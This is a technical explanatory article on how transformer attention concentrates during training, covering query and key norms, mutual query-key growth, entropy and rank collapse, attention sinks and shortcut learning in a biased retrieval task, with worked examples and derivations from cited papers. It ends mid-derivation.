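# Attention concentration and shortcut learning in transformer retrieval tasks

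## What do retrieval, attention concentration and shortcut mean?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors using attention, an operation in which each vector collects a weighted mix of the others. Today's language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Part of their work is retrieval, which means finding the one position in the input that already holds the correct output and reading it. A network that does this well puts most of its attention on very few positions, which is called attention concentration. However, the network may have learned a shortcut, which means it finds the position by using a cue that marks it in only part of the training data. The shortcut fails wherever the cue is missing.

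*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training a one-layer transformer on a retrieval task with an easy cue in about half of the samples. A common failure was that the network found the answer only when the cue was present. The paper traces this failure to the lengths of certain vectors in the attention formula, so the formula needs explaining first.

### How attention assigns its weights

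The vectors in the sequence are tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one, in an image model for a patch of the picture, and in a toy task it is just a list of numbers. The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn each token vector $x$ into a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$. To work out what one token receives, take its query and compute the dot product with the key of every token $j$, divided by the square root of the key dimension $d$. The result is the attention logit:

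$$\ell_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_i e^{\ell_i}}$$

The receiving token gets the weighted average of all the values. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the information comes from, and $W_V$ determines what that information is. A layer can run several of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. Each operation is called a head, and the QUEST toy model has only one.

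Classifiers also usually make their prediction from the output of a [CLS] token, an extra learned vector that corresponds to no part of the input. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) put this token before the image patches in their Vision Transformer and read the class from its output, as the language model BERT had done with text. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that the token is identical for every input sequence.

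### Twenty tokens

Because the softmax is exponential, modest differences between logits become large differences between weights. If one of 20 tokens has logit $z$ and the other nineteen have logit 0, the weight on the token with logit $z$ is $e^z/(e^z+19)$.

| Logit $z$ | Weight on that token | Weight on each other token | Attention entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 3.00 |
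| 3 | 0.514 | 0.026 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 0.955 | 0.002 | 0.32 |

The last column follows the definition that Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, use for the weights of a single query:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

Entropy is highest when all tokens share the weight equally (here $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm) and zero when one token has all of it. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens that receive substantial weight. This count is 20 in the top row, about 8 in the middle row and 1.4 in the bottom row.

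The weight also depends on the number of competing tokens. Among 1,000 tokens, the same logit of 6 gives a weight of only 0.29. Picking one token out of a long sequence therefore takes larger logits than picking one out of a short sequence, so a network trained to retrieve may produce large logits because the task requires them.

### Length and angle

A dot product equals the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The logit therefore splits into three factors, apart from the constant:

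$$\ell_j = \frac{\|q\| \, \|k_j\| \cos\theta_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Govindarajan and colleagues base their whole argument on this split. The query norm $\|q\|$ is a factor in every logit for that query, so it controls how sharp the distribution is but cannot change which token gets the most weight. Doubling the query in the example above turns the row for $z = 3$ into the row for $z = 6$. The cosine measures how closely a key's direction matches the query's.

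The key norm $\|k_j\|$ scales only token $j$'s logit, so it can change how the tokens rank. Suppose one key has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and another has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5. The product of length and cosine is 0.9 for the first key and 1.0 for the second, so the second token gets the higher logit even though its key matches the query less closely. Across many queries, a longer key raises its token's share of attention and lowers every other token's share, but only for queries with which it has a positive cosine. When the cosine is negative, extra length lowers the token's logit.

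A token's share of attention depends on how its key compares with the other keys, since doubling every key has the same effect as doubling the query. Doubling $W_K$ while halving $W_Q$ leaves every attention weight unchanged, so a key norm without the query norm is not evidence of sharp attention.

Key norms differ in practice. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, Balasubramanian (2026) measured them in nine pretrained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Averaged over each model's layers, their standard deviation was 15% to 31% of their mean. Even the most uniform single layer, at 11%, varied more than random Gaussian keys would. He also notes that the squared distance between query and key, $\|q\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k + \|k\|^2$, has a last term that penalizes long keys. Dot-product attention has no such term, so a key that points in roughly the right direction isn't penalized for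 extra length.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ does not prevent attention from concentrating as queries and keys grow longer during training. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the constant because the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance components has variance $d$, and large logits push the softmax into regions where its gradients nearly vanish. The division corrects only for the number of dimensions.

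### One direction that scores every token

Now hold the query fixed. Since $k_j = W_K x_j$, the dot product can be regrouped:

$$q \cdot k_j = q^\top W_K x_j = (W_K^\top q) \cdot x_j = w \cdot x_j$$

The vector $w = W_K^\top q$ is the effective attention direction. For this query, everything that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do comes down to $w$: a token scores high if it reaches far along $w$, near zero if it is perpendicular to it, and negative if it points the other way. (Here $x_j$ is the token as it enters the attention step, after the network has added position information and rescaled it.)

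In general, each query has its own $w$. In a one-layer model, however, the [CLS] query is computed before the [CLS] token has received any information from the input, so it is the same for every sample. At any point in training, a single direction $w$ therefore ranks the tokens of the entire dataset, which is why models this small can be analyzed completely. This no longer holds in the second layer of a deeper model, because the [CLS] vector there already carries information about the particular input.

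In *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a simple retrieval task. Each input is a sequence of random vectors. One has a mean shifted along a hidden direction $k^\star$, and its location changes from sample to sample; the others have mean zero. The output is that token's projection on a second hidden direction $v^\star$, plus noise. For one setting of the variance, all tokens have the same expected squared length, so picking the longest one does not work. A linear model on the whole sequence does no better than a constant guess, because the location of the relevant token changes. A simplified attention layer, with a vector $k$ in the role of $w$ and a vector $v$ to read off the value, recovers both hidden directions when trained by gradient descent. The proof replaces the softmax with a simpler function that treats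 each token separately, and it assumes that training uses the exact expected error, with no sampling noise.

In that task, the same direction marks the answer in every sample. There is no second marker that could mislead the model, so it has no shortcut to learn.

### The shortcut and the general rule

Suppose a trainee clerk has to copy the amount due from each invoice in a pile. This is a retrieval task because the number is already on the page, among dozens of others. Half of the invoices come from a supplier that prints the amount due in red. A trainee who is told only "right" or "wrong" may well settle on copying the red number. This is a shortcut, which works on every invoice with red ink (the biased samples) but leaves the trainee guessing on the rest. Copying the number that equals the sum of the items, including tax, is a general rule because it finds the answer on every invoice.

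Trained networks also take shortcuts on real data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

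Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut slightly differently than retrieval tasks require. They call a decision rule a shortcut if it passes tests on data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, stars always appear in two corners of the image and moons in the other two. A network trained on these images classifies by location, and falls to random guessing when location no longer predicts the shape. Nothing in the training images contradicts the location rule, so training could not correct it.

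The retrieval case is odder because the cue is absent from many of the training samples, so a network that relies on it keeps making errors that training ought to correct. Incomplete data doesn't explain why the network can keep relying on the cue anyway. For the researcher, though, a constructed retrieval task leaves less room for argument about which solution is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this depends on human expectations, but here whoever wrote the data generator knows which token holds the answer in every sample.

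A model that retrieves correctly also concentrates its attention. In the 20-token example, equal weights would make the answer token only one twentieth of the average that [CLS] receives, too little to stand out from the other nineteen. At $z = 3$, the answer token outweighs the other nineteen combined. Low entropy in a retrieval task is therefore as likely to be a sign of success as of trouble, and it is a fault only when the concentration depends on the wrong cue.

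Checking where a network attends is also not enough to tell whether it uses the shortcut or the general rule. On a red invoice, both trainees look at the same number. Similarly, on a biased sample, a network with the shortcut and one with the general rule can have the same entropy, attended position and correct output. The two networks behave differently on samples without the cue.

This holds for tasks with a single relevant position. When many positions carry evidence, concentration can cause errors even if the model attends to relevant positions. Govindarajan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of several macaws. A classifier with standard attention relies on only a few of the birds and misclassifies the image when noise covers them.

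### Entropy collapse, rank collapse and attention sinks

Three other terms in the literature are easy to confuse with concentration on a shortcut. One is entropy collapse, which Zhai and colleagues define as pathologically low attention entropy and which they found together with oscillating or diverging loss. They tested the connection by multiplying all attention logits of a Vision Transformer by ten partway through training. Doing this at epoch 10 sent the entropy to almost zero and made training unstable, but when they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered with some loss of accuracy. Entropy collapse concerns how sharp the attention is and whether training stays stable, whereas a network can hold a shortcut without any instability.

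Rank collapse means that the token representations become alike, so the sequence no longer carries much information. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, contrast it with entropy collapse in untrained networks. If the random query and key weights are small, every token receives nearly the same average, and after enough layers all tokens look the same. If the weights are large, entropy collapse occurs and each query attends to a few arbitrary tokens. Measurements in *Force without transmission* (2026) are consistent with this account of rank collapse. Attention in rank-collapsed networks was close to uniform, at 0.94 to 0.99 of the maximum entropy, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy ones. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) remarks that rank collapse and entropy collapse seem mutually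 exclusive, but cites a theoretical analysis that finds them compatible.

An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of attention while carrying little information, typically the first token of a text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the attention heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a query that has no relevant token must still put its weight somewhere. Researchers still disagree about what sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) lists two interpretations, that a sink is a null position for heads with nothing to do or that it holds information the model collects later. *Contribution Weights* (2026) disputes that sinks are passive, because language models predict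 text less accurately as the sink's contribution is reduced.

The dispute hardly matters for telling a sink from a shortcut, because a sink contains little or none of the answer, while the token that a shortcut picks out in a biased sample contains all of it.

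## How do queries and keys make each other grow?

Gradients reach a head's queries and keys only through its attention logits. The derivation therefore starts with how a small change in one logit of a single query, such as the [CLS] query in a one-layer model, affects the loss.

### The gradient on one logit

The head outputs the weighted average of the values, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $o$, then $e_j = \delta \cdot v_j$ is the change in the loss per unit of extra weight on token $j$. It is negative if more weight on token $j$ would lower the loss.

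The weights sum to one, so none of them can change alone. If $\ell_j$ rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the softmax raises $a_j$ by $\epsilon\, a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_i$ by $\epsilon\, a_i a_j$. Multiplying each change by its $e$ and adding them up gives

$$r_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j} = a_j\,(e_j - \bar e), \qquad \bar e = \sum_i a_i e_i$$

The bracket compares token $j$ with the average of what the query currently reads. Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of any token that is more useful than this average. The factor $a_j$ makes the change proportional to the attention the token already has.

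In the earlier example with 20 tokens, if $e = -1$ for the answer token and 0 for the rest, the gradient on the answer token's logit is −0.048 at equal weights. It reaches −0.25 when that logit is 3 and shrinks to −0.043 when it is 6. As attention concentrates on the answer token, the concentration speeds up until the token has half of the attention, then slows down.

Now suppose a wrong token has the logit of 6. The answer token's weight is then 0.002 and the gradient on its logit is −0.0024, a twentieth of its size at equal weights, so a useful token that the head ignores gets only a weak correction.

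### From the logit to the query and the keys

Since $\ell_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j r_j k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\, r_j\, q$$

The query's gradient is a weighted sum of keys. Each key's gradient is a multiple of the query, or a sum of such multiples when there are several queries. For the same $r_j$, a key twice as long moves the query twice as far, and a query twice as long moves every key twice as far. Govindarajan and colleagues call this mutual growth "cross-play".

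Moving further is not the same as getting longer, though. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared lengths change as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|q\|^2 = \frac{d}{dt}\sum_j \|k_j\|^2 = -2\sum_j r_j \ell_j$$

If all logits grew by one percent, the loss would change by one percent of the sum on the right, $\sum_j r_j \ell_j$. So the query and the keys lengthen exactly when sharper attention would lower the loss, and shorten when it would raise the loss. The growth of the weight matrices depends on the average of this sum over the training samples. In a task where half of the samples contain an easy cue, those samples contribute to growth once attention picks out the cue, while the other half counteract it to the extent that sharp attention makes their errors worse.

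### Reversed attention

In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) studied the backward pass of GPT models, the step that computes the gradients. They collected the softmax gradients of all queries in a matrix $R$, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Apart from the factor $1/\sqrt d$, a row of $R$ is the list of $r_j$ above. They call the matrix reversed attention because it works like an attention matrix. Attention weights multiply the values to give the output, and $R$ multiplies the keys to give the gradients of the queries, and the queries to give the gradients of the keys. Unlike attention weights, the entries of $R$ can be negative, and each row sums to zero.

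Their example is the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target, in the small version of GPT-2. In one of the heads with the largest reversed attention, ordinary attention rests mainly on the first token, a line break. The row of $R$ for the last word, "of", stands out instead, and its main entry is in the column for "tomato". A training step would move the query of "of" towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the line break, and it would move the key of "tomato" towards the query of "of". (On the sign, Katz and Wolf contradict themselves. By the formula, a negative entry pulls query and key together, as one of their captions has it, while a sentence in their text has it the other way round.)

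In the QUEST paper's appendix, Govindarajan and colleagues use this matrix to argue for cross-play. They argue that when key norms grow, the queries that attend to those keys grow too, which makes the keys grow further. They infer this from the form of the gradients and give no theorem on how fast the norms grow or when they stop.

Their claim that $R$ concentrates on the same tokens as attention, so that these tokens dominate the updates, needs correcting because each row of $R$ sums to zero. In the case of the wrong token with logit 6, the entry for that token is +0.0023 and the entry for the answer token is −0.0024, before the constant. The ignored answer token therefore has as much influence on the query's update as the token with nearly all the attention. The whole row has become small, so learning from this sample is slow. The GPT-2 example fits this, since ordinary and reversed attention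 peak on different tokens.

### What multiplication does to a small advantage

A model with two numbers shows why it matters that the logit is a product. Let the strength of a logit be $u = qk$, where $q$ and $k$ are plain numbers that start out equal. Let the loss push $u$ upwards with a constant pressure $g$, so that $\partial L/\partial u = -g$. Then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = gk, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = gq, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = g\,(k^2+q^2) = 2gu$$

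and therefore $u(t) = u(0)\,e^{2gt}$. If a single merged parameter stored $u$ directly, the same pressure would give $u(t) = u(0) + gt$. With $u(0) = 0.01$, the two models reach these values at $t = 2.3$:

| Pressure $g$ | Product $qk$ | Merged parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Ratio | 10 | 2 |

A twofold advantage in pressure has become tenfold in the product model, and at $t = 4.6$ it would be a hundredfold. With the merged parameter, the advantage stays at about twofold. The product model grows more slowly at first, because a small $q$ and a small $k$ each contribute little to the other's growth. At pressure 1, it overtakes the merged parameter only after about $t = 2.8$.

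If $q$ and $k$ start out unequal, their difference shrinks as $e^{-gt}$ while their sum grows as $e^{gt}$, so they end up nearly equal. Exponential growth can describe only the early part of training, because the model keeps the pressure constant, whereas in a real head the gradient fades once attention is concentrated and the samples are solved.

### The same effect in a whole matrix

For a one-layer model with a [CLS] query, the effective attention direction $w = W_K^\top q$ scores every token. Let $x_c$ be the [CLS] vector as it enters the attention step, treated as fixed, and let $p = -\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j r_j x_j$, averaged over the training samples. The vector $p$ is the direction in which a change of $w$ lowers the loss fastest. Putting the gradients of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into $w$ gives

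$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \left(\|q\|^2 I + \|x_c\|^2\, W_K^\top W_K\right) p$$

If the model stored $w$ as a free vector, the right-hand side would be $p$. The first term in the bracket speeds up learning in all directions as the query grows. The second speeds it up most in the directions that $W_K$ already stretches. Suppose $q$ and $x_c$ have length 1, and let $b$ be the bias vector, the fixed vector near which the answer token lies in biased samples. If $W_K$ stretches $b$ by a factor of 3 and every perpendicular direction by 1, a pull along $b$ is multiplied by 10, and an equally strong pull in a perpendicular direction is multiplied by 2. The cue that the key matrix amplifies first therefore gets a fivefold advantage at the next step, with no change in the data.

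*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) proves the general version. It compares a model with separate query and key matrices to one with a single merged matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. If the query and key matrices start out balanced, in a sense defined below, the separate model follows the merged model's gradient multiplied by a factor proportional to the size of $M$. Doubling $M$ therefore doubles how fast it changes for the same gradient. When the matrices are single numbers, the factor reduces to the $2u$ of the scalar model.

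*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) examines a longer stretch of training, in a one-layer transformer for binary classification that starts with very small random weights. With weights this small, attention is almost uniform. The leading term of the loss contains only the value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices, because the effect of the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, is multiplied by two more small factors. In the first stage, the value and feed-forward matrices therefore grow while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ hardly move. The value matrix aligns with one direction, computed from the label-weighted averages of the inputs.

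The second stage begins when these outer matrices have almost stopped changing. Chen and Luo treat them as fixed, and obtain to leading order

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = F\,W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = F^\top W_Q$$

(The paper's weight matrices are the transposes of the ones used here.) This is the scalar model with a matrix, $F$, in place of the pressure. $F$ depends on the data and on what the outer matrices have learned. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, act as separate pressures. The part of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that corresponds to a singular value $s$ grows as $e^{st}$. If two parts start equal and have singular values of 1 and 0.5, then at $t = 2.3$ the stronger part is about three times the weaker one in each matrix and ten times in their product, as in the table. If $F$ has a single largest singular value, both matrices, divided by their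 overall size, approach rank one, meaning that only one direction is left in each. The paper calls this rank collapse, a term also used for the loss of rank in token representations, but here the weight matrices lose rank.

Their experiments show the same order of events. In a one-layer model trained on synthetic data, the loss first fell quickly while the outer matrices became organized. The loss then plateaued while the effective rank of the query and key matrices dropped sharply. A two-layer model trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, went through the same stages, but it lacked the layer normalization that most transformers have.

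On this account, the query-key circuit in a retrieval task grows towards tokens that the value and feed-forward matrices have already learned to use, because $F$ contains those matrices. Low rank alone does not indicate a shortcut. In a one-layer model that reads only the [CLS] output, all samples share the same query input, so $F$ has only one nonzero singular value, whichever rule the model is learning.

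### Why neither matrix grows alone

The two matrices also constrain each other's size. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the merged matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. The chain rule and gradient flow give

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = -W_K G^\top, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = -W_Q G$$

Now differentiate $W_Q W_Q^\top$ and $W_K W_K^\top$ with the product rule. Both derivatives come out as

$$-\left(W_Q G W_K^\top + W_K G^\top W_Q^\top\right)$$

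so their difference is zero, and

$$W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top = \text{constant}$$

Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove this conservation law for the balanced case, where the constant is zero. The derivation works for any $G$, so the law holds for any data and loss, as long as the two matrices affect the loss only through their product.

Adding up the diagonal entries shows that the sum of the squared entries of $W_Q$ minus that of $W_K$ never changes. If both sums start at 1 and the one for $W_K$ rises to 50, the one for $W_Q$ must also rise to 50. The law links the overall sizes of the two matrices but doesn't determine the lengths of individual keys. $W_K$ can grow almost entirely in one direction, so that only tokens near the bias vector get long keys. This happens in the failed runs of the QUEST toy task.

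Ordinary training only approximates gradient flow. A step of size $\eta$ changes the difference by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, which is small at low learning rates but can accumulate.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, adds $-\lambda W_Q$ and $-\lambda W_K$ to the two equations. The difference then decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$ instead of staying constant, so the law no longer holds. Because this decay brings the two matrices closer to balance, it doesn't let either one grow alone.

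The law holds even less well under Adam. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves at about the same speed whether the gradient is large or small. In an idealized version of the scalar model, $q$ and $k$ both grow at speed 1, whatever the pressure. Starting from 0.1 each, they reach 2.4 at $t = 2.3$, and $u$ reaches 5.76 whether the pressure is 1 or 0.5, so the tenfold advantage disappears. The quantity $q - k$ now stays constant instead of $q^2 - k^2$, and $u$ grows quadratically.

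A matrix keeps some of the competition, because two cues share the same entries and the stronger pull determines which way an entry moves. Still, the argument for cross-play is weakened because Govindarajan and colleagues derive it from plain gradients but train the toy model with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Under Adam, persistently long keys do not make the steps of the query parameters much larger, but only make each step change the logit more. The product form still speeds up growth, but the exponential curve of the scalar model does not predict the growth in that experiment.

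Adam can also enlarge weights without mutual growth. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Zhai and colleagues derived a lower bound on the spectral norm of an idealized Adam update. If the gradient has little noise, every entry of the update is close to +1 or −1, and a $w \times w$ matrix of such entries stretches some vector by at least $\sqrt w$. For a width of 768, as in the base-size Vision Transformer, this bound is about 28, and it is still about 20 if the noise in every entry is as large as the mean. Wide query and key matrices can therefore quickly develop large spectral norms because Adam gives all entries steps of similar size.

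### How large norms permit low entropy

In their 2023 paper, Zhai and colleagues also proved how low the entropy can fall when the query and key matrices have a given size. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of the merged query-key matrix, which they write as $W_K W_Q^\top$, multiplied by the spectral norm of $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the $T$ input tokens. With logits that are not divided by $\sqrt d$, the entropy of every query's attention satisfies

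$$H \ge \ln\bigl(1 + (T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

The right-hand side of the formula is the entropy of the earlier case in which one token has logit $z = \sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}$ and all others have logit 0. For 20 tokens, $\sigma = 2.92$ corresponds to $z = 3$, so the entropy cannot fall below 2.12 nats. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers this limit to 0.32 nats, and doubling it again lowers it to 0.0015. The limit falls exponentially for large norms.

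Under a lower bound of this kind, large norms are necessary but not sufficient for entropy collapse. If the tokens are perpendicular to $w$, attention stays uniform however large the matrices are. Small norms rule out collapse as long as the inputs are bounded, which layer normalization ensures in most transformers.

Two years later, Giorlandino and Goldt calculated how random weights of a given size affect attention in the typical case. They treated one row of an untrained attention matrix like a physical system that has many possible states with random energies and settles into a handful of them when cold enough. Larger initial query and key weights correspond to a lower temperature. In the limit of long sequences, a sharp threshold separates spread-out attention from entropy collapse. At the threshold, the standard deviation of the logits is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T}$, where $T$ is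 the sequence length, so logits can be about one and a half times as spread out in a sequence of 1,000 tokens as in a sequence of 20 before attention collapses.

They also trained 60-layer BERT-style models on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories. The models whose initial weights were above the threshold failed to train. They attribute this to attention being frozen onto tokens picked by chance. This agrees with the gradient on the logits, where every term contains the factor $a_j$ and so is small when the token has little attention weight.

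### Does norm growth cause the collapse?

In unstable runs, norms rise and entropy falls at about the same time, which would also happen if a third factor, such as a high learning rate, drove both. Determining whether one causes the other requires interventions that change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

The easiest part to establish is that large logits lower the entropy. Giorlandino and Goldt set the size of the initial weights by hand, before training could confound the result, and found that large weights concentrated attention. Zhai and colleagues multiplied all logits of a Vision Transformer by ten partway through training, which immediately concentrated attention without changing the weights.

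It is harder to say whether low entropy then makes training unstable. In the temperature experiment, Zhai and colleagues also measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction of parameter space. Above a certain sharpness, the optimizer's steps overshoot and training diverges. The early intervention pushed the sharpness over this threshold and the late one did not, which explains why the model recovered only from the late one. But the experiment can't show that low entropy alone caused the instability, because multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies the factor that carries gradients from the logits back to the queries and keys.

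Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a single learned number, so the norm can still change, but only through that number. With the usual training recipe, a base-size Vision Transformer diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup, but with σReparam it converged under all eight. This is good evidence that uncontrolled weight norms cause the instability, but weaker evidence about queries and keys in particular, because Zhai and colleagues applied the method to every linear layer and also removed layer normalization.

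None of these experiments tests whether mutual growth is what makes the norms large. Testing this requires cutting the connection between queries and keys, which Govindarajan and colleagues did by normalizing the keys, a method called QUEST. In an unstable training run of a base-size Vision Transformer with standard attention, the query norms and largest logits kept rising. With QUEST, they stayed stable. This result is consistent with mutual growth but doesn't isolate its effect, because normalizing the keys also prevents long keys from drawing attention.

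When Govindarajan and colleagues normalized only the queries (QNorm) in their toy task, the result fit this account less well. Doubling $W_Q$ then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to $W_Q$ and, under gradient flow, $W_Q$ keeps its size. The conservation law no longer applies, and $W_K$ can grow alone. It did so in the failed runs, where the keys of the biased answer tokens grew longer during training and the model found the answer only through the bias vector. So neither the shortcut nor the long keys that come with it require mutual growth. The paper claims only that mutual growth accelerates the process in standard attention.

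Concentration doesn't depend on mutual growth either. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained one-layer models on synthetic sequences of 64 tokens, in which some tokens identified the class and others occurred in every class. When the query-key and output-value circuits were each merged into a single matrix, attention concentrated on the informative tokens, even though the model had no separate queries and keys to enlarge each other. When both circuits were factorized, the model often predicted correctly with weak attention to those tokens. If mutual growth were the main cause of concentration, the factorized model should have had sharper attention than the merged one. The difference seems to come from how fast the query-key circuit learns relative to the output-value circuit.

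A more direct test would be to train the biased retrieval task with a merged query-key matrix, using the same optimizer and range of learning rates. Govindarajan and colleagues compared only variants with separate queries and keys. If the merged model relied on the bias vector just as often, mutual growth would at most affect how quickly the shortcut forms.

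## Does faster query and key learning make attention sharper?

Vashisht and Ramaswamy argue that attention becomes sharper when the query-key circuit, which determines where the head looks, learns faster than the output-value circuit, which turns what the head reads into a prediction. While the output-value circuit is still learning, the loss stays high, and the query-key circuit can lower it by moving more attention to useful tokens. They control the relative speed through the learning rates, which set how far a parameter moves for a given gradient:

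$$\rho = \frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}$$

The experiments support the claim for tokens that really are informative. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when some tokens are misleading.

### Four versions of one model

The synthetic task is to predict the next token, which is determined by the class the sequence belongs to. For example, one class might contain "cat sat on the mat" and another "dog sat on the rug". Words such as "sat" and "on" are common tokens, which occur in every class, while "cat" and "rug" are class-specific. The experiment used four classes with 10 class-specific tokens each, plus 10 common tokens.

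A model can store each of its two circuits as two matrices (factorized) or as their product (merged), which gives four versions. All four learned to predict with high confidence. Attention was sharp in the fully merged version and in the version that factorizes only the query-key circuit, but not in the fully factorized one.

Learning speed can explain the differences between the four versions. A factorized circuit learns faster as its weights grow, which leads to exponential growth. Factorizing only the query-key circuit therefore gives it the largest speed advantage over the other circuit, while factorizing both cancels much of that advantage. To test this explanation, Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised the query-key learning rate. Attention moved towards the class-specific tokens in all four versions, and the fully factorized and fully merged models became more like the model that factorizes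 only the query-key circuit. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the four versions because it changes the learning speed without changing the model's form.

A heat map called DTAP, for Distinct Token Attention–Prediction, shows the results. The horizontal axis is the share of attention on the relevant tokens, and the vertical axis is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Each cell gives the percentage of examples with that combination. The model answers examples in the top right correctly with focused attention, and those in the top left correctly with diffuse attention.

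Attention Confidence (AC) is the percentage of examples in the right half of this map, where the relevant tokens get more than half of the attention. Attention Confidence & Model Confidence (ACMC) counts only the examples in the top half of that region, where the model is also confident in the correct answer. The paper's main text describes ACMC as a percentage of the confidently correct examples, but the worked example in its appendix divides by all examples, so ACMC cannot exceed AC.

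### When the pressure to sharpen disappears

To find out why a fast output-value circuit leaves attention diffuse, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the attention by hand. They gave the class-specific tokens a total share $\alpha$ and the common tokens the rest, so that the output-value circuit received the mixture

$$\tilde x = \alpha\,\bar x_{\text{specific}} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar x_{\text{common}}$$

where the bars denote averages. They then trained only the output-value circuit and measured how much the loss would fall if $\alpha$ rose by 0.005. This is the incentive to sharpen.

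With a factorized output-value circuit, the loss came close to zero even at $\alpha = 0.2$. The incentive lasted about 100 epochs, long enough for attention to rise to about 0.4, then quickly disappeared. With a merged circuit, the loss fell more slowly at shares between 0.2 and 0.8, and the incentive stayed high over a wider range.

The output-value circuit can do this because the task is classification. Once it has learned which tokens belong to which class, it can amplify a faint trace of "cat" in the mixture and ignore the common words. This does not work in a retrieval task with random content. If the answer token makes up a fifth of the mixture, multiplying the mixture by five restores the answer but also amplifies the other tokens, which the circuit cannot distinguish from the answer. Attention therefore has to sharpen for the model to succeed, whatever the learning rates. Their ratio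 may matter less for final sharpness in retrieval than in classification, although it could still affect which cue the model learns to attend to first.

### Two coupled equations

The theorem covers a simplified task with $M$ classes, each with $b$ class-specific tokens. A sequence has $m$ positions with class-specific tokens and $n$ with background tokens. The class-specific tokens are perpendicular to each other and to the background tokens, which average to zero. Both circuits are merged, start at zero and follow gradient flow on the exact expected loss.

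Under these assumptions, each circuit grows in a fixed direction, so a single number describes its state. For the query-key circuit this number, $\mu_{QK}$, is simply the logit of every class-specific position, while background positions keep a logit of 0. The attention mass on the class-specific tokens is then

$$\alpha = \frac{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}}}{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}} + n}$$

For $m = 5$ and $n = 50$, the mass is 0.09 at $\mu_{QK} = 0$, 0.67 at $\mu_{QK} = 3$ and 0.94 at $\mu_{QK} = 5$. The two numbers change as follows:

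$$\frac{d\mu_{OV}}{dt} = \frac{\eta_{OV}\,\alpha}{b\,(e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1)}$$

$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{dt} = \frac{\eta_{QK}\,(M-1)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}}{M b^2\,(e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1)}$$

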